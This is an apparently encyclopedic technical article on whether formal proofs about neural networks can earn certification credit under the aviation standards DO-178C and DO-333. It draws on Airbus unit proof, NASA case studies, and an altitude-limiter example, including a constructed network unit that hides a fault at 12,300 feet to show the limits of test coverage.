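# Certification credit under DO-333 for proofs about neural networks

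## Airborne software approval and the idea of certification credit

Software in a civil aircraft needs approval from an aviation authority, and applicants (the companies seeking approval) usually get it by following a standard called DO-178C. RTCA, a US standards organisation, published DO-178C in 2011 along with DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, which are techniques for proving mathematically that software has a given property. A test shows only that the software behaved well in the cases someone tried. Under DO-333, an applicant can offer a proof in place of some of the reviews and tests that DO-178C requires. If the authority accepts the proof, the applicant receives certification credit for it. DO-333 was written for code that people design from written requirements. Researchers have since learned to prove properties of neural networks, which acquire their behaviour from data, and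 manufacturers want to use such networks in aircraft. It is still unsettled whether proofs about neural networks can receive the same credit.

### Objectives, levels and the chain from requirement to code

Apart from the rules for engines, US airworthiness regulations hardly mention software. They set requirements for the aircraft and its equipment, and the applicant has to show that the software lets the aircraft meet them. The main US guidance on how to do this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), in which the agency accepts DO-178C as one means of showing compliance, though not the only one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) counterpart is *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. ED-12C is the European name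 for DO-178C.

DO-178C consists mainly of objectives, which are results that the applicant has to show, for instance that the source code complies with the requirements it implements. It also describes activities that can achieve the objectives and the evidence to keep. The number of objectives that apply depends on the software's assurance level, from A to E. This level comes from the safety assessment of the whole system rather than from the software team. The assessment grades each function by the worst outcome its failure could cause.

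| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a heavier crew workload | 62 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or some inconvenience | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

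At the higher levels, someone other than the author must also check more of the work. The premise is that more rigorous development leaves fewer errors in the software. A level is not a failure rate, and DO-178C contains no method for calculating the probability that level A software will fail.

Development starts from the system requirements assigned to software. Engineers turn these into high-level requirements, which state what the software has to do, and then into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write source code directly from them. A compiler translates the source code into executable object code, the program that runs on the aircraft's processor. The applicant has to show that each item complies with the one it was derived from, and to record which parts of the two correspond. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) explain in *Framework for Certification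 of AI-Based Systems* that this tracing is meant to ensure that every line of code is there for a reason and that no requirement goes unaddressed.

### One requirement checked three ways

A small autopilot function, for example, takes the altitude the crew selects and passes it on as the target altitude, capped at 41,000 feet. Its low-level requirement might be to set the target to 41,000 feet if the selected altitude is greater than that, and to the selected altitude otherwise. The source code is two or three lines long.

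An engineer can compare those lines with the low-level requirement and record that they match. This review is evidence for the objective that the source code complies with the low-level requirements. A second engineer can run the compiled program on the aircraft's processor with selected altitudes of 30,000, 41,000 and 41,001 feet. These tests are evidence for a separate objective, that the executable object code complies with the low-level requirements. Tests with a negative altitude, or with the largest number the input can hold, are evidence for a third objective, that the object code handles abnormal input.

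A proof that the target never exceeds the limit has two cases. If the selected altitude is above 41,000, the code sets the target to 41,000. Otherwise, the target equals the selected altitude, which is at most 41,000. The limit therefore holds for every input, including those never tested.

Because this proof is about source code, it addresses the same objective as the review, and an authority could accept it in the review's place. It does not automatically address the objective that the tests served. Suppose the program stores the target as a signed 16-bit number, whose largest value is 32,767. On a typical machine, 41,000 is then stored as −24,536. One test on the real processor would catch this error, which a proof that treated altitudes as ideal whole numbers would miss. The proof also covers only half of the requirement. It shows that the target never exceeds 41,000 feet, which would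 also be true of a program that always set the target to zero. The applicant still has to show, by proof or by review, that the code passes on lower altitudes unchanged.

Certification credit is the authority's acceptance that a piece of evidence satisfies a stated objective, wholly or in part. Because credit is tied to objectives, using formal methods or running many tests does not earn it automatically, and a proof that earns credit for one objective may earn none for another. Applicants have to decide early which objectives their evidence is meant to satisfy. When a project uses a supplement such as DO-333, the FAA expects the certification plan to state which objectives apply to which software components and how the planned activities will satisfy them.

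### Structural coverage

Tests only sample behaviour, so DO-178C includes a check on how much of the code they reach, called structural coverage. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code ran. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B they must also make every decision, such as the comparison with 41,000, come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, under which the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the limiter acts only when the altitude is above 41,000 and a switch is on, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and two with only one of them true.

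Engineers use the measurement mainly to find code that the requirements do not explain. If a programmer left in a debugging line that sets the target to zero whenever the crew selects 12,300 feet, tests based on the requirement would very probably all pass, because the testers would have no reason to try 12,300. But the coverage record would show that the line never ran. The engineers would then have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there. Full coverage shows only that the tests exercised every part of the code's structure, not that the code is correct. An applicant who replaces tests with proofs loses this check, and DO-333 has conditions meant to make up for the loss.

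### The supplements and the tool standard

DO-333 is one of three technique supplements. DO-331 covers model-based development, in which engineers build software from graphical or mathematical models, and DO-332 covers object-oriented programming. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* explains that the supplements add, modify or delete content in the core standard where the technique calls for it. The FAA does not let an applicant use a supplement without DO-178C, and a project that combines techniques has to apply more than one supplement.

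A related standard, DO-330, covers tools. A program that searches for proofs can itself contain errors. If an applicant relies on a tool's output without checking it another way, DO-330 gives the process for justifying that reliance, which is called tool qualification.

This system already allows for proofs about conventional code. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller applied three kinds of formal method to one example, a dual-channel flight guidance system. They used theorem proving, which derives a property by logical steps; model checking, which searches the states a system can reach; and abstract interpretation, which analyses a program over whole ranges of values at once. They aimed to illustrate what evidence each method could supply for DO-178C's verification objectives, without attempting a complete certification.

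### Networks and learning assurance

In a feed-forward neural network, numbers enter at one end and pass through successive layers without looping back. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, sums them and adds a constant. In a ReLU network (the letters stand for rectified linear unit) the units of the inner layers then replace any negative result with zero. With one inner layer, the whole calculation is

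h = max(0, W₁x + b₁)  and  y = W₂h + b₂,

where x holds the inputs, h the values of the inner layer and y the output, while W₁ and W₂ hold the weights and b₁ and b₂ the constants. The altitude limiter needs a single inner unit: h = max(0, 41,000 − x) and y = 41,000 − h. For a selected altitude of 30,000 feet, h is 11,000 and y is 30,000. For 45,000 feet, h is zero and y is 41,000.

Engineers normally set weights with a training algorithm rather than by hand like this. The algorithm starts from arbitrary weights, compares the network's outputs with known answers for many examples, and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. For the altitude limiter, it might finish with h = max(0, 40,975 − 1.0004x) and y = 40,980 − 0.9991h. Since h is never negative, y can never exceed 40,980 feet, so the limit can still be proved for every input. However, the network does not meet the other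 half of the requirement exactly, since it returns about 10,037 feet when given 10,000. The original requirement contains no tolerance, so one must be added before anyone can prove that the network meets it.

Networks for tasks such as spotting other aircraft in camera images have millions of weights or more. Gariel and colleagues observe that engineers cannot tie requirements to lines of code in these networks, because the function lies in the weights. The code mostly performs multiplications and additions, and would work equally well for a network with a different task. Structural coverage therefore loses most of its value. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, states that a single test case can reach 100% coverage, since every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

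The first networks that authorities are prepared to consider do not continue learning in flight. Their weights stay fixed after training, so they can be analysed beforehand. The trained model is the network as it leaves training, generally on powerful computers on the ground, while the inference model is the version that engineers convert to run on the aircraft. According to a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, quoted in Aviation Today (2021), everything in the training process influences the result, including the hardware, whereas the environment on board is close to classical avionics except for the specialised processors that networks may need. Conversion can alter what the network computes. For example, if it rounds the constants in the trained limiter to the nearest 300 feet to save memory, 40,980 becomes 41,100, and the limit proved for the trained model does not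 hold for the inference model.

EASA addresses software derived from data through learning assurance. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024) defines this as the planned and systematic actions used to substantiate that errors in a data-driven learning process "have been identified and corrected". Learning assurance applies to the ML constituent, which is one or more trained models together with the processing of data before and after them. The constituent must meet its requirements and generalise, that is, perform adequately on data not used in training. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through verification, while learning assurance follows a W, whose steps EASA (2021) set out in its second report with Daedalean. The first descent runs from requirements through data management and learning process management to training, and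 the first ascent verifies the learning. The second descent converts the trained model into an inference model. The second ascent verifies and integrates that model, adds an independent check of data and learning, and returns to the requirements.

Learning assurance does not yet have the standing of DO-178C. In Issue 02, EASA described its objectives as a first usable set, not definitive guidance, and said that it would initially accept no ML constituent containing items at level A or B. The agency has since proposed EASA specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to them. ED-324, an industry standard for machine learning, is also still a draft. The *WG-114* page of EUROCAE, RTCA's European partner, gives a target date of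 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the first release to cover levels C and D only. They also report that the FAA has proceeded case by case, agreeing a method of compliance for a small Collins Aerospace network that performs a level D function, recommending cruise altitudes to pilots.

DO-333 has settled rules for proofs, but they were written for code that people develop from requirements. The guidance for neural networks is new and still changing. In the altitude example, the proof of the limit was equally valid whether an engineer or a training algorithm had supplied the numbers. It is still unclear whether an authority can give a proof about a trained ReLU network the same credit as a proof about conventional code.

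## What DO-333 requires before a proof counts

DO-333 is RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), which RTCA charges for. (DO-278A is the counterpart of DO-178C for ground-based air traffic systems.) Brown, Delseny and colleagues describe its contents in detail in the openly available *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*. They wrote it in 2010 for the group drafting the supplement, so it describes a draft. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, quote from the published version and report how two aircraft manufacturers used proof.

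In DO-333, a formal method is a formal analysis carried out on a formal model. The model represents some aspect of the software and can be a set of requirements written in logic, a state diagram, or the source code. It can also be object code, provided that the analysis treats each instruction as having the same effect that it has on the processor. The analysis must establish that a property holds in every case the model covers.

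Applicants can use proof for a handful of objectives or for many, and they need not formalise every requirement. DO-178C continues to govern the rest. Brown and colleagues add that writing requirements in a formal notation creates no new obligations by itself. DO-333 applies once the applicant wants the results of a formal analysis to count as verification evidence. Its demands, which are spread over several tables of objectives, come down to five conditions:

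1. Every notation used in the analysis has an exact, mathematically defined syntax and semantics.
2. The applicant justifies the claim that the method of analysis is sound.
3. The applicant states and justifies every assumption behind the analysis.
4. The result holds for the executable object code.
5. Where proof replaces testing, the applicant achieves the aims of structural coverage in another way.

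Conditions 1 to 3 apply to any formal analysis offered as evidence. Meeting condition 4 takes separate work when the proof is about source code and the objective is about the compiled program.

### Notation, soundness and assumptions

A notation has an exact syntax if fixed rules decide which expressions are well formed. It has exact semantics if each of those expressions has a single mathematical meaning. The requirement for the altitude limiter can take this form, with s for the selected altitude and t for the target:

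if s > 41,000 then t = 41,000; if s ≤ 41,000 then t = s.

Nobody could write "keep the target at a safe altitude" in this way without first deciding which altitudes are safe.

An exact formula can still misstate what the engineers meant. Brown and colleagues therefore call for a review or analysis showing that the formal statement is a conservative representation of the informal requirement, meaning that any program that satisfies the formula also satisfies the requirement. For the upper limit alone, t ≤ 40,900 is conservative and t ≤ 41,100 is not. They warn that conservativeness may be difficult to establish when the two versions differ greatly in meaning. A theorem prover cannot establish it, because the informal requirement is written in ordinary language.

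The sources define soundness slightly differently. Under the 2010 draft, a method is unsound if it can report a property as true "when it may not be true". AbsInt, which sells analysis tools, quotes the supplement's wording as "when it is not true" on its page *Relation to safety standards*. The difference has little practical effect because the definition applies to the method, not to a single run. A program that tested a million altitudes and then reported the limit as proved might be right about this limiter, but the same method would eventually approve a faulty one, so it is unsound under either wording.

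A sound method is allowed to leave a question open. Suppose a program subtracts a number x from itself, and x lies between 0 and 50,000. An analyser that tracks only the range of each number will conclude that the result lies between −50,000 and 50,000, although it is always zero. If the requirement is that the result must never be negative, the analyser raises a false alarm, but it is still sound, because the true result lies inside the range it gave. False alarms take up engineers' time but don't put a false claim into the evidence. They can also make a tool useless, so developers reduce them by tailoring the tool to one kind of program. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, reports that the analyser Astrée gave almost no false alarms on the family of Airbus control programs its developers had specialised it for, and that it could handle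 500,000 lines of code.

Assumptions need the same care, because a proof shows only that the property holds when its assumptions are true. Brown and colleagues give the target computer and data range limits as examples, and Moy and Ledinot mention the range of values a sensor can deliver. If a proof about the limiter assumes that the selected altitude is never negative, the applicant has to show that the control panel cannot send a negative number. A proof that treats altitudes as ideal whole numbers also assumes that the processor can store them, which was false in the 16-bit example.

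One way to justify an assumption is to prove it with another tool. *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, describes how Airbus does this. Its program prover assumes that arithmetic never overflows and that certain references to memory are valid and do not overlap. The analyser Astrée checks those assumptions. The prover also treats floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, as exact real numbers. Another analyser, Fluctuat, proves that the rounding errors are small enough for this to be acceptable.

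### From source code to object code

Some proofs analyze the compiled program directly, so they need no further step to show that they apply to it. Airbus uses a tool called aiT to calculate an upper bound on how long each task can run, using the binary program and a model of the processor and its memory controller. Another tool, Stackanalyzer, bounds the working memory that a task can use. Moy and Ledinot write that proving functional properties, such as whether the limiter returns the right altitude, is feasible only on the source code.

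The applicant then has to establish property preservation by giving evidence that what was proved about the source code still holds after compilation. Brown and colleagues compare this with how engineers commonly measure structural coverage on source code and use the result to judge tests of the object code, which also requires some confidence in the compilation.

The usual method is to trace the object code back to the source. Coding rules can ban features that make this difficult, and engineers can set the compiler to preserve the order in which the program makes its decisions. Applicants could instead qualify the compiler, but Moy and Ledinot say few do, because of the effort. Souyris and colleagues describe two mathematical alternatives. A separate program can prove after each compilation that the output is equivalent to the source, or the compiler's developers can prove once that it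 always produces equivalent code. By 2018, Airbus was introducing CompCert, a compiler proved in the second way, for level A software. Brahmi and colleagues report that CompCert also removes the need to compare source and object code, which level A usually requires.

### The substitute for structural coverage

Structural coverage exposes missing tests, missing requirements and unexplained code, but the percentage of statements executed is meaningless for a proof, because a proof does not execute the program. In the presentation *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, Joyce (2011) asked what would make formal methods "at least as good as" the conventional approach, and pointed to the guidance on unintended functions. DO-333 addresses this problem through four activities.

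The applicant must show that the verification fully covers each requirement. A proof does this more thoroughly than tests because it covers every path through the code and every value of the data. The applicant must still confirm that each requirement has a proof and that the assumptions hold. An unjustified assumption, like a missing test, leaves some real situations unexamined.

The applicant must also show that the set of requirements is complete. Moy and Ledinot quote the two parts of this demand: "For all input conditions, the required output has been specified", and "For all outputs, the required input conditions have been specified." For example, the forgotten debugging line in the limiter set the target to zero at 12,300 feet, which still satisfies t ≤ 41,000. If that is the only formal requirement, the proof succeeds despite the error. Adding the requirement that t = s at lower altitudes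 makes the proof fail, which exposes the line.

Part of the completeness check is mechanical. A tool can confirm that the cases do not overlap and that together they cover every input. If someone had written the limiter's cases as s > 41,000 and s < 41,000, the tool would report that no case covers exactly 41,000 feet. Checking that each case mentions every output is also easy. If the limiter had to light a lamp when it reduced the crew's selection, both cases would need to specify the lamp's state. But if nobody had thought of the lamp, no tool could detect the omission, and Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot solve this problem in general. Under the 2010 draft, an applicant who could not demonstrate completeness had to go back to structural coverage analysis.

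Next, the applicant looks for unintended data flow, meaning any dependence between inputs and outputs that the requirements do not call for. The limiter should read the selected altitude and write the target altitude. If it also overwrote a number that the stall warning uses, every proof about the target would still succeed. The applicant would find the problem by listing everything the function reads and writes and comparing the list with the design. The engineers would then add a missing requirement or remove the code.

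Finally, the applicant looks for extraneous code, which cannot be traced to any requirement. It includes dead code, which is present by mistake and can never run. The draft had named dead code and also deactivated code, which engineers include deliberately but do not intend to run in a given configuration. According to Moy and Ledinot, the published text requires "review or analysis (other than formal)" for this task. They explain that formal analysis is excluded because, by a result from computability theory, no program can correctly identify all unreachable code in every other program. A tool that kept false alarms to a useful level would have to miss some instances, which would make it unsound. An engineer therefore has to read the code. This takes less work if the other three activities have gone well, because they then give some confidence that code which can run does nothing unintended,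 and the engineer can look mainly for code that cannot run.

### The verification tables

DO-333 adapts the tables in which DO-178C lists its verification objectives. Five of them matter here.

| Table | What the applicant verifies | What proof can replace | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| FM.A-3 | High-level requirements | Reviews of formally written requirements | Review of whether the formal version keeps the intended meaning |
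| FM.A-4 | Low-level requirements and software architecture | Reviews, including the check against high-level requirements | The same, and review of requirements added during design |
| FM.A-5 | Source code | Reviews, including the check against low-level requirements | Review against coding standards that a tool cannot check |
| FM.A-6 | Executable object code | Some tests | Tests on the target hardware |
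| FM.A-7 | The verification itself | Structural coverage, through the four activities | Review for extraneous code |

Brown and colleagues describe proof about requirements, design and source code as a particular case of the analysis that DO-178C already allows, and the objectives stay the same. For example, a tool can check that two requirements do not conflict, as they would if one capped the target altitude at 41,000 feet and another passed on any selection up to 43,000. Engineers have to resolve such a conflict before going on, because anything follows from contradictory statements. Proof is better suited than testing to requirements containing "always" or "never", which no finite set of tests can in general verify. However, it cannot show that there is a good reason for a derived requirement, which is one that engineers add during design without a direct source in the level above.

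The tables for requirements, design and source code contain extra objectives about the use of formal methods, but the table for object code does not. *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains why. The paper comes from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group, and is informational, not guidance. It states that using proof on object code does not change what the applicant has to show about that code. Using proof does affect table FM.A-7, where objective FM-10 applies if the applicant has used formal methods to verify the object code against its requirements.

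For object code, the applicant has to show that the program meets both levels of requirements under normal conditions and copes with abnormal ones. Airbus has used proof for both purposes on individual functions. Dassault Aviation has tried it for abnormal conditions in the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. Moy and Ledinot report that Dassault's engineers defined normal conditions as ranges of the input variables and abnormal conditions as wider ranges. The engineers then proved that a few hundred internal conditions would still hold, about 85% of them by abstract interpretation and the rest by deductive proof. The comparison with testing is limited because Dassault had previously analyzed abnormal conditions manually.

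Proof cannot replace all tests of object code. Brown and colleagues write that testing will remain mandatory and will be the primary means of verifying object code. One reason is that DO-178C requires engineers to check that the software works when it is loaded into the target hardware. Souyris and colleagues give another reason, which does not depend on the standard. Airbus often develops flight control computers and their software almost from scratch for a new aircraft, and large test campaigns on the new machines also uncover hardware faults.

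### The NASA case studies

When DO-333 appeared, NASA expected companies to need more guidance before they could use it routinely. In 2012 its Langley Research Center gave Boeing and Rockwell Collins a study task that produced the case studies by Cofer and Miller. These are meant to help both applicants and certification authorities. The case studies share one example, a flight guidance system, which compares the aircraft's actual motion with the motion the crew or the flight plan calls for and issues pitch and roll commands to reduce the difference.

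The three methods that Cofer and Miller applied to this system suit different objectives. Theorem proving can establish that a design or a program complies with its requirements, even when the number of possible states is unlimited. Brown and colleagues note that such proofs can be hard or impossible to construct, but that checking a finished one is usually trivial. Model checking suits systems with a finite number of states, and could settle whether two conflicting guidance modes can ever be active together. If they can, the tool produces a counterexample showing how. If the model is too large for the tool, the question stays open. Abstract interpretation works on the program and needs the least input from engineers. It is useful for checking the accuracy and consistency of source code, including the absence of errors such as overflow, and for checking limits on time and memory.

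The case studies show how an applicant might prepare evidence, but not whether an authority would accept it, because they were not a certification project. Airbus had already had such evidence accepted for real aircraft.

### Unit proof at Airbus

In 2002 Airbus began using proof in place of unit tests, which check individual functions against their low-level requirements. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, by Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, describes the introduction of proof for a critical application on the A380. Airbus later used it on the A400M and the A350. Military Embedded Systems reports that DO-333 documents the A380 case.

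In unit proof, an engineer writes the low-level requirements for each function in logic during detailed design, stating what must be true when the function starts and when it ends. A programmer then writes the function in C. A tool, originally Caveat, works backwards from the required result to the conditions that would guarantee it, and tries to prove that those conditions hold. If the function calls others, the tool replaces them with simplified stand-ins, so each proof concerns one function.

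Brahmi and colleagues give the example of a function in a driver for hardware that moves data without occupying the processor. The function reports the state of a transfer and must read a status register exactly once. It returns "busy" if the busy bit is set, "error" if the busy bit is clear and the error bit is set, and "OK" if both are clear. These cases cover every possible reading without overlap, and the tool proved the C code correct without human help.

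DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, was the standard in force during the A380 project. It had no settled way to replace tests with proofs, so Airbus had to get the certification authorities to agree to unit proof as an alternative method of compliance. Souyris and colleagues report that the central issue was coverage. A proof is exhaustive for one property, but the authorities also needed to know that the properties together described everything the code could do. Airbus showed, partly by formal proof and partly by review, that the set of properties was complete.

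The later account by Moy and Ledinot shows how the same process meets the four activities in DO-333:

- Engineers express each requirement as a property, prove it, and verify every assumption.
- The tool checks that the requirements specify some behaviour for every input, and engineers check by hand that they give a value for every output.
- The tool extracts the data flow from the code, and engineers compare it with the design.
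- Someone independent reads the source code to find parts that can never run.

Airbus also analysed the object code to make sure that the compiler preserved the proved properties, and it qualified the tools. For Caveat, this meant running it on a representative set of cases and checking the results.

The limited scope of the change probably helped. Duprat and colleagues stress that unit proof affected only the design phase and the verification of individual functions. Airbus still wrote its high-level requirements in ordinary language and tested the integrated software against them, including its timing and its behaviour on the hardware. Souyris and colleagues also describe integration proof, a more ambitious technique that covers a group of functions that call one another, but they had not yet found a satisfactory coverage argument for it.

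Airbus has since made it easier to combine proofs and tests. In the process that Brahmi and colleagues describe, a file records whether engineers will prove or test each function, and the tested functions must meet the structural coverage criterion for their level. On two medium-sized projects, unit proof could verify about 90% of the implementation, and about 90% of the proofs were automatic once engineers had supplied certain facts about the loops in the code. Airbus had not reached its target of cutting the cost of design and unit verification by 75%, though its engineers were confident of a 50% gain in productivity. These figures come from the people who developed the process, and they say they had no definitive measurements of productivity.

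The authorities' acceptance of unit proof is firmer evidence than the savings, but it applies to functions for which an engineer had specified every output before the proof began. This condition is much harder to meet for a network trained on examples.

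## Whether a trained network fits the standard's assumptions

One argument that DO-333 already covers proofs about neural networks is that a network on an aircraft is software, and DO-333 covers proofs about airborne software. The committee drafting ED-324 agrees that a network is software. EUROCAE is writing that standard jointly with SAE International, a standards organisation for the aerospace and car industries, which calls it ARP6983. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of the draft to the FAA, states that a deployed model "is software" and is either correct or incorrect.

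A network on an aircraft has two parts that need different evidence. The inference code does the arithmetic, and the learned function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the code produces with a particular table of weights. DO-333 as written applies to the inference code. It is doubtful that the standard applies to the learned function, because it assumes that low-level requirements exist, that code traces to requirements, and that an engineer can recognise extraneous code.

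### The inference code

The inference code for a feed-forward ReLU network is short, and nothing in it refers to altitudes or aircraft. It loops through the layers and, within each layer, through the units. For each unit, a third loop does the multiplications and additions. In the hidden layers, a comparison then replaces a negative result with zero.

Engineers can write ordinary low-level requirements for such a program, for example that it must calculate max(0, Wx + b) for each inner layer with no more than a stated rounding error. The kinds of proof Airbus uses then apply. Tools can show that the loops end, that the program never reads past the end of the table, that the sums do not overflow, and that memory use and running time stay within limits. Running time is easier to bound than in most programs because the number of multiplications does not depend on the input. An applicant could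 meet all five of DO-333's conditions in the usual way.

These proofs remain valid if someone replaces the table of weights, provided the new numbers stay within the ranges the proofs assume. The code caps an altitude at 41,000 feet with the altitude limiter's weights, but returns zero for every altitude if the table is full of zeros. The proofs about the code hold in both cases, so they are not evidence that the aircraft will receive the right altitude.

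### What serves as a low-level requirement

Training produces a network's weights directly from examples, without anyone writing low-level requirements. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel propose treating the trained model itself as the low-level requirements. They take the idea from an example in DO-331, the supplement on model-based development, in which software engineers receive a finished design model and write code directly from it. A trained network can be used in the same way because it consists of simple arithmetic. The high-level requirements are then the written requirements from which the team developed the network.

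A low-level requirement that gives the trained network's formula meets DO-333's test of exact notation. The trained altitude limiter, for example, is h = max(0, 40,975 − 1.0004x) and y = 40,980 − 0.9991h, which has only one mathematical meaning. A proof that the source code calculates this formula could earn credit for the objective that source code complies with low-level requirements. But the formula is only what the training algorithm produced, which may not be what the engineers wanted.

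Whether the limiter works therefore falls under a different objective, that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones. A proof about the learned function would belong there, in table FM.A-4, where proof can replace a review. It would not directly replace the tests of object code in table FM.A-6. Human review is hardly possible here, since people cannot judge accuracy or consistency by reading weights. Dmitriev and colleagues instead run the model with test data, much as DO-331 allows engineers to simulate a design model. A proof could give stronger evidence than those runs if engineers stated the high-level requirement formally.

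Engineers must also identify derived requirements and report them to the people doing the safety assessment. The trained limiter's small errors at lower altitudes are an example, since no requirement called for them. Nobody can list all such additions in a large network.

### Tracing numbers to requirements

Even the four numbers in the trained limiter do not trace neatly to the two parts of the requirement, which are to cap high altitudes and to pass on lower ones unchanged. The number 40,980 sets the cap, but it also enters the calculation for every lower altitude. The numbers 40,975 and 1.0004 fix the point at which the cap takes effect, but they also affect every output below it. An engineer can work out what each number does when there is one inner unit, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practically impossible for a network whose behaviour depends on a large number of automatically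 adjusted weights.

In the slides *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Cofer, who works on formal methods at Collins Aerospace, calls the traceability objectives "irrelevant" to networks, because neither the weights nor the lines of code represent design choices made to meet a requirement.

One proposed substitute traces requirements to the training data. Aravantinos and Diehl, in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), refine the high-level requirements into a model of the conditions the data must cover, and link that model to the training set. They also propose recording each version of the network that training produces and the improvement in its score. A reviewer whose comments appear with the paper praised the record of versions but objected that the link to the data gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. The objection is sound,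 because a link from a requirement about fog to a folder of foggy images shows that the engineers collected the images, but the network may still fail in fog.

### Why one test runs every line

Structural coverage is informative only when different inputs take different paths through the code. In inference code, every input passes through every layer and every unit, so a single test executes every statement. The stricter coverage criteria add little, because a single test usually exercises both outcomes of every decision. Each loop condition is true while the loop continues and false when it ends. The only other decision is whether a unit's sum is negative, and in a network with hundreds of units, one input will usually produce both outcomes. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment by Pei, Cao and others in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage.

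The forgotten debugging line in the altitude limiter, which set the target to zero at 12,300 feet, shows what this costs. A network can contain the same fault without any extra line of code. Take the limiter with its exact, hand-set weights and add three inner units:

a = max(0, x − 12,299), b = max(0, x − 12,300), c = max(0, x − 12,301).

If the output layer subtracts 12,300 × (a − 2b + c) from the target, the target falls to zero at 12,300 feet, where a is 1 and b and c are zero. The subtraction has no effect at 12,299 feet and below, where all three units are zero, or at 12,301 feet and above, where their contributions cancel exactly. At 30,000 feet, for instance, the units are 17,701, 17,700 and 17,699, so a − 2b + c is zero.

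A test at 30,000 feet runs every line of this network's inference code and returns the right answer. It also makes all four inner units positive, so coverage would also be full if it were measured by active units instead of lines. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, list such measures among possible remedies for higher assurance levels, but say they need further analysis.

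DO-333 requires a person to look for extraneous code, but they would find none here because the faulty behaviour uses the same lines of code as the correct behaviour. The fault is in a combination of ordinary-looking numbers, which someone might spot among three added units but not among millions.

A proof of the upper limit alone misses the fault, as with the debugging line, but trying to prove the right property can find it. If engineers try to prove that the network leaves lower altitudes unchanged, a suitable verifier would return an altitude at or very near 12,300 feet as a counterexample. DO-333 already calls for complete requirements when proof replaces testing. That makes sense for networks, though the search for extraneous code does not. The condition is hard to meet because engineers often use networks when they cannot write down the required output for every input.

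### Weights as parameter data

DO-178C defines a parameter data item as a file, such as a configuration table or a database, that influences the software's behaviour without altering its executable object code. A file of neural network weights seems to fit this definition exactly. If authorities agreed, applicants could verify the inference code once and each file of weights separately, under the existing objective that the file is correct and complete, without needing a new standard for that step.

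Section 6.6 of DO-178C requires the applicant to verify "all behavior of the Executable Object Code" that results from the contents of a parameter file. Dmitriev and colleagues accept that this verification is practical for a small set of simple parameters, but they judge it impossible for a large network that nobody can understand, and they exclude the approach from their proposal.

Their objection is strongest when people verify the table by reading it and running tests. A proof covers a whole range of inputs at once, so for a small network it might satisfy the demand, at least for the properties that engineers have specified. Cofer likewise suggests it may be possible to show that some simple networks contain no unintended function. But "all behavior" is hard to cover, because an applicant can prove ten properties of a table and leave an eleventh kind of behaviour unexamined. "Correct"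 also has no meaning without a statement of what the outputs should be. Treating weights as parameter data would fit network proofs into the existing standard, but the applicant would still have to supply that statement.

### The runway-sign network

Most of these problems do not arise at level D, the lowest level with any objectives. DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements there and does not require structural coverage. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that an applicant can use existing methods to meet every level D objective for a network.

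*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* uses the example of a hypothetical system that finds airport signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. The least critical version reads the signs out to the pilot, who can still see them, so a failure would have only a minor effect. A version that brakes automatically would be level C, and one that guides an autonomous aircraft would be level B or A.

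The team generated about 1,000 images of four airports with a flight simulator and kept 500, using 55% for training, 15% for validation during development and 30% for testing. It also labelled about 50 frames from videos of real aircraft taxiing. The network had to detect more than 95% of the signs, a threshold the team chose arbitrarily. Average precision on the real and simulated test images together exceeded 99%. Separate tests covered poor light, poor visibility and objects with text that were not signs. Engineers reviewed the requirements and the training data, and checked that at least one test covered each requirement.

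None of this evidence was a proof. Dmitriev and colleagues tested the network on an ordinary computer and left out integration with aircraft hardware, arguing that this work is the same for any software. No certification authority took part, so the study supports the claim that the objectives can be met but doesn't show that an authority approved the network. The main requirement is statistical, and a network that misses one sign in 25 satisfies it, so a proof that something holds in every case has no obvious role in showing compliance.

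In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues later aimed for level C by adding a second network. It has a different architecture, and different people built it in another programming language and trained it on images from another simulator. A monitor passes on the first network's answer only if both networks report the same kind of sign in roughly the same place. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that if the networks fail independently, each needs only level D assurance for the whole system to reach level C.

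The team analysed 23 objectives that level C adds or that bear on its approach:

| How the team dealt with the objective | Number |
|---|---|
| Met directly, mostly by tests and reviews | 14 |
| Tested on the model instead of the executable object code | 4 |
| Justified by the two-network design | 5 |

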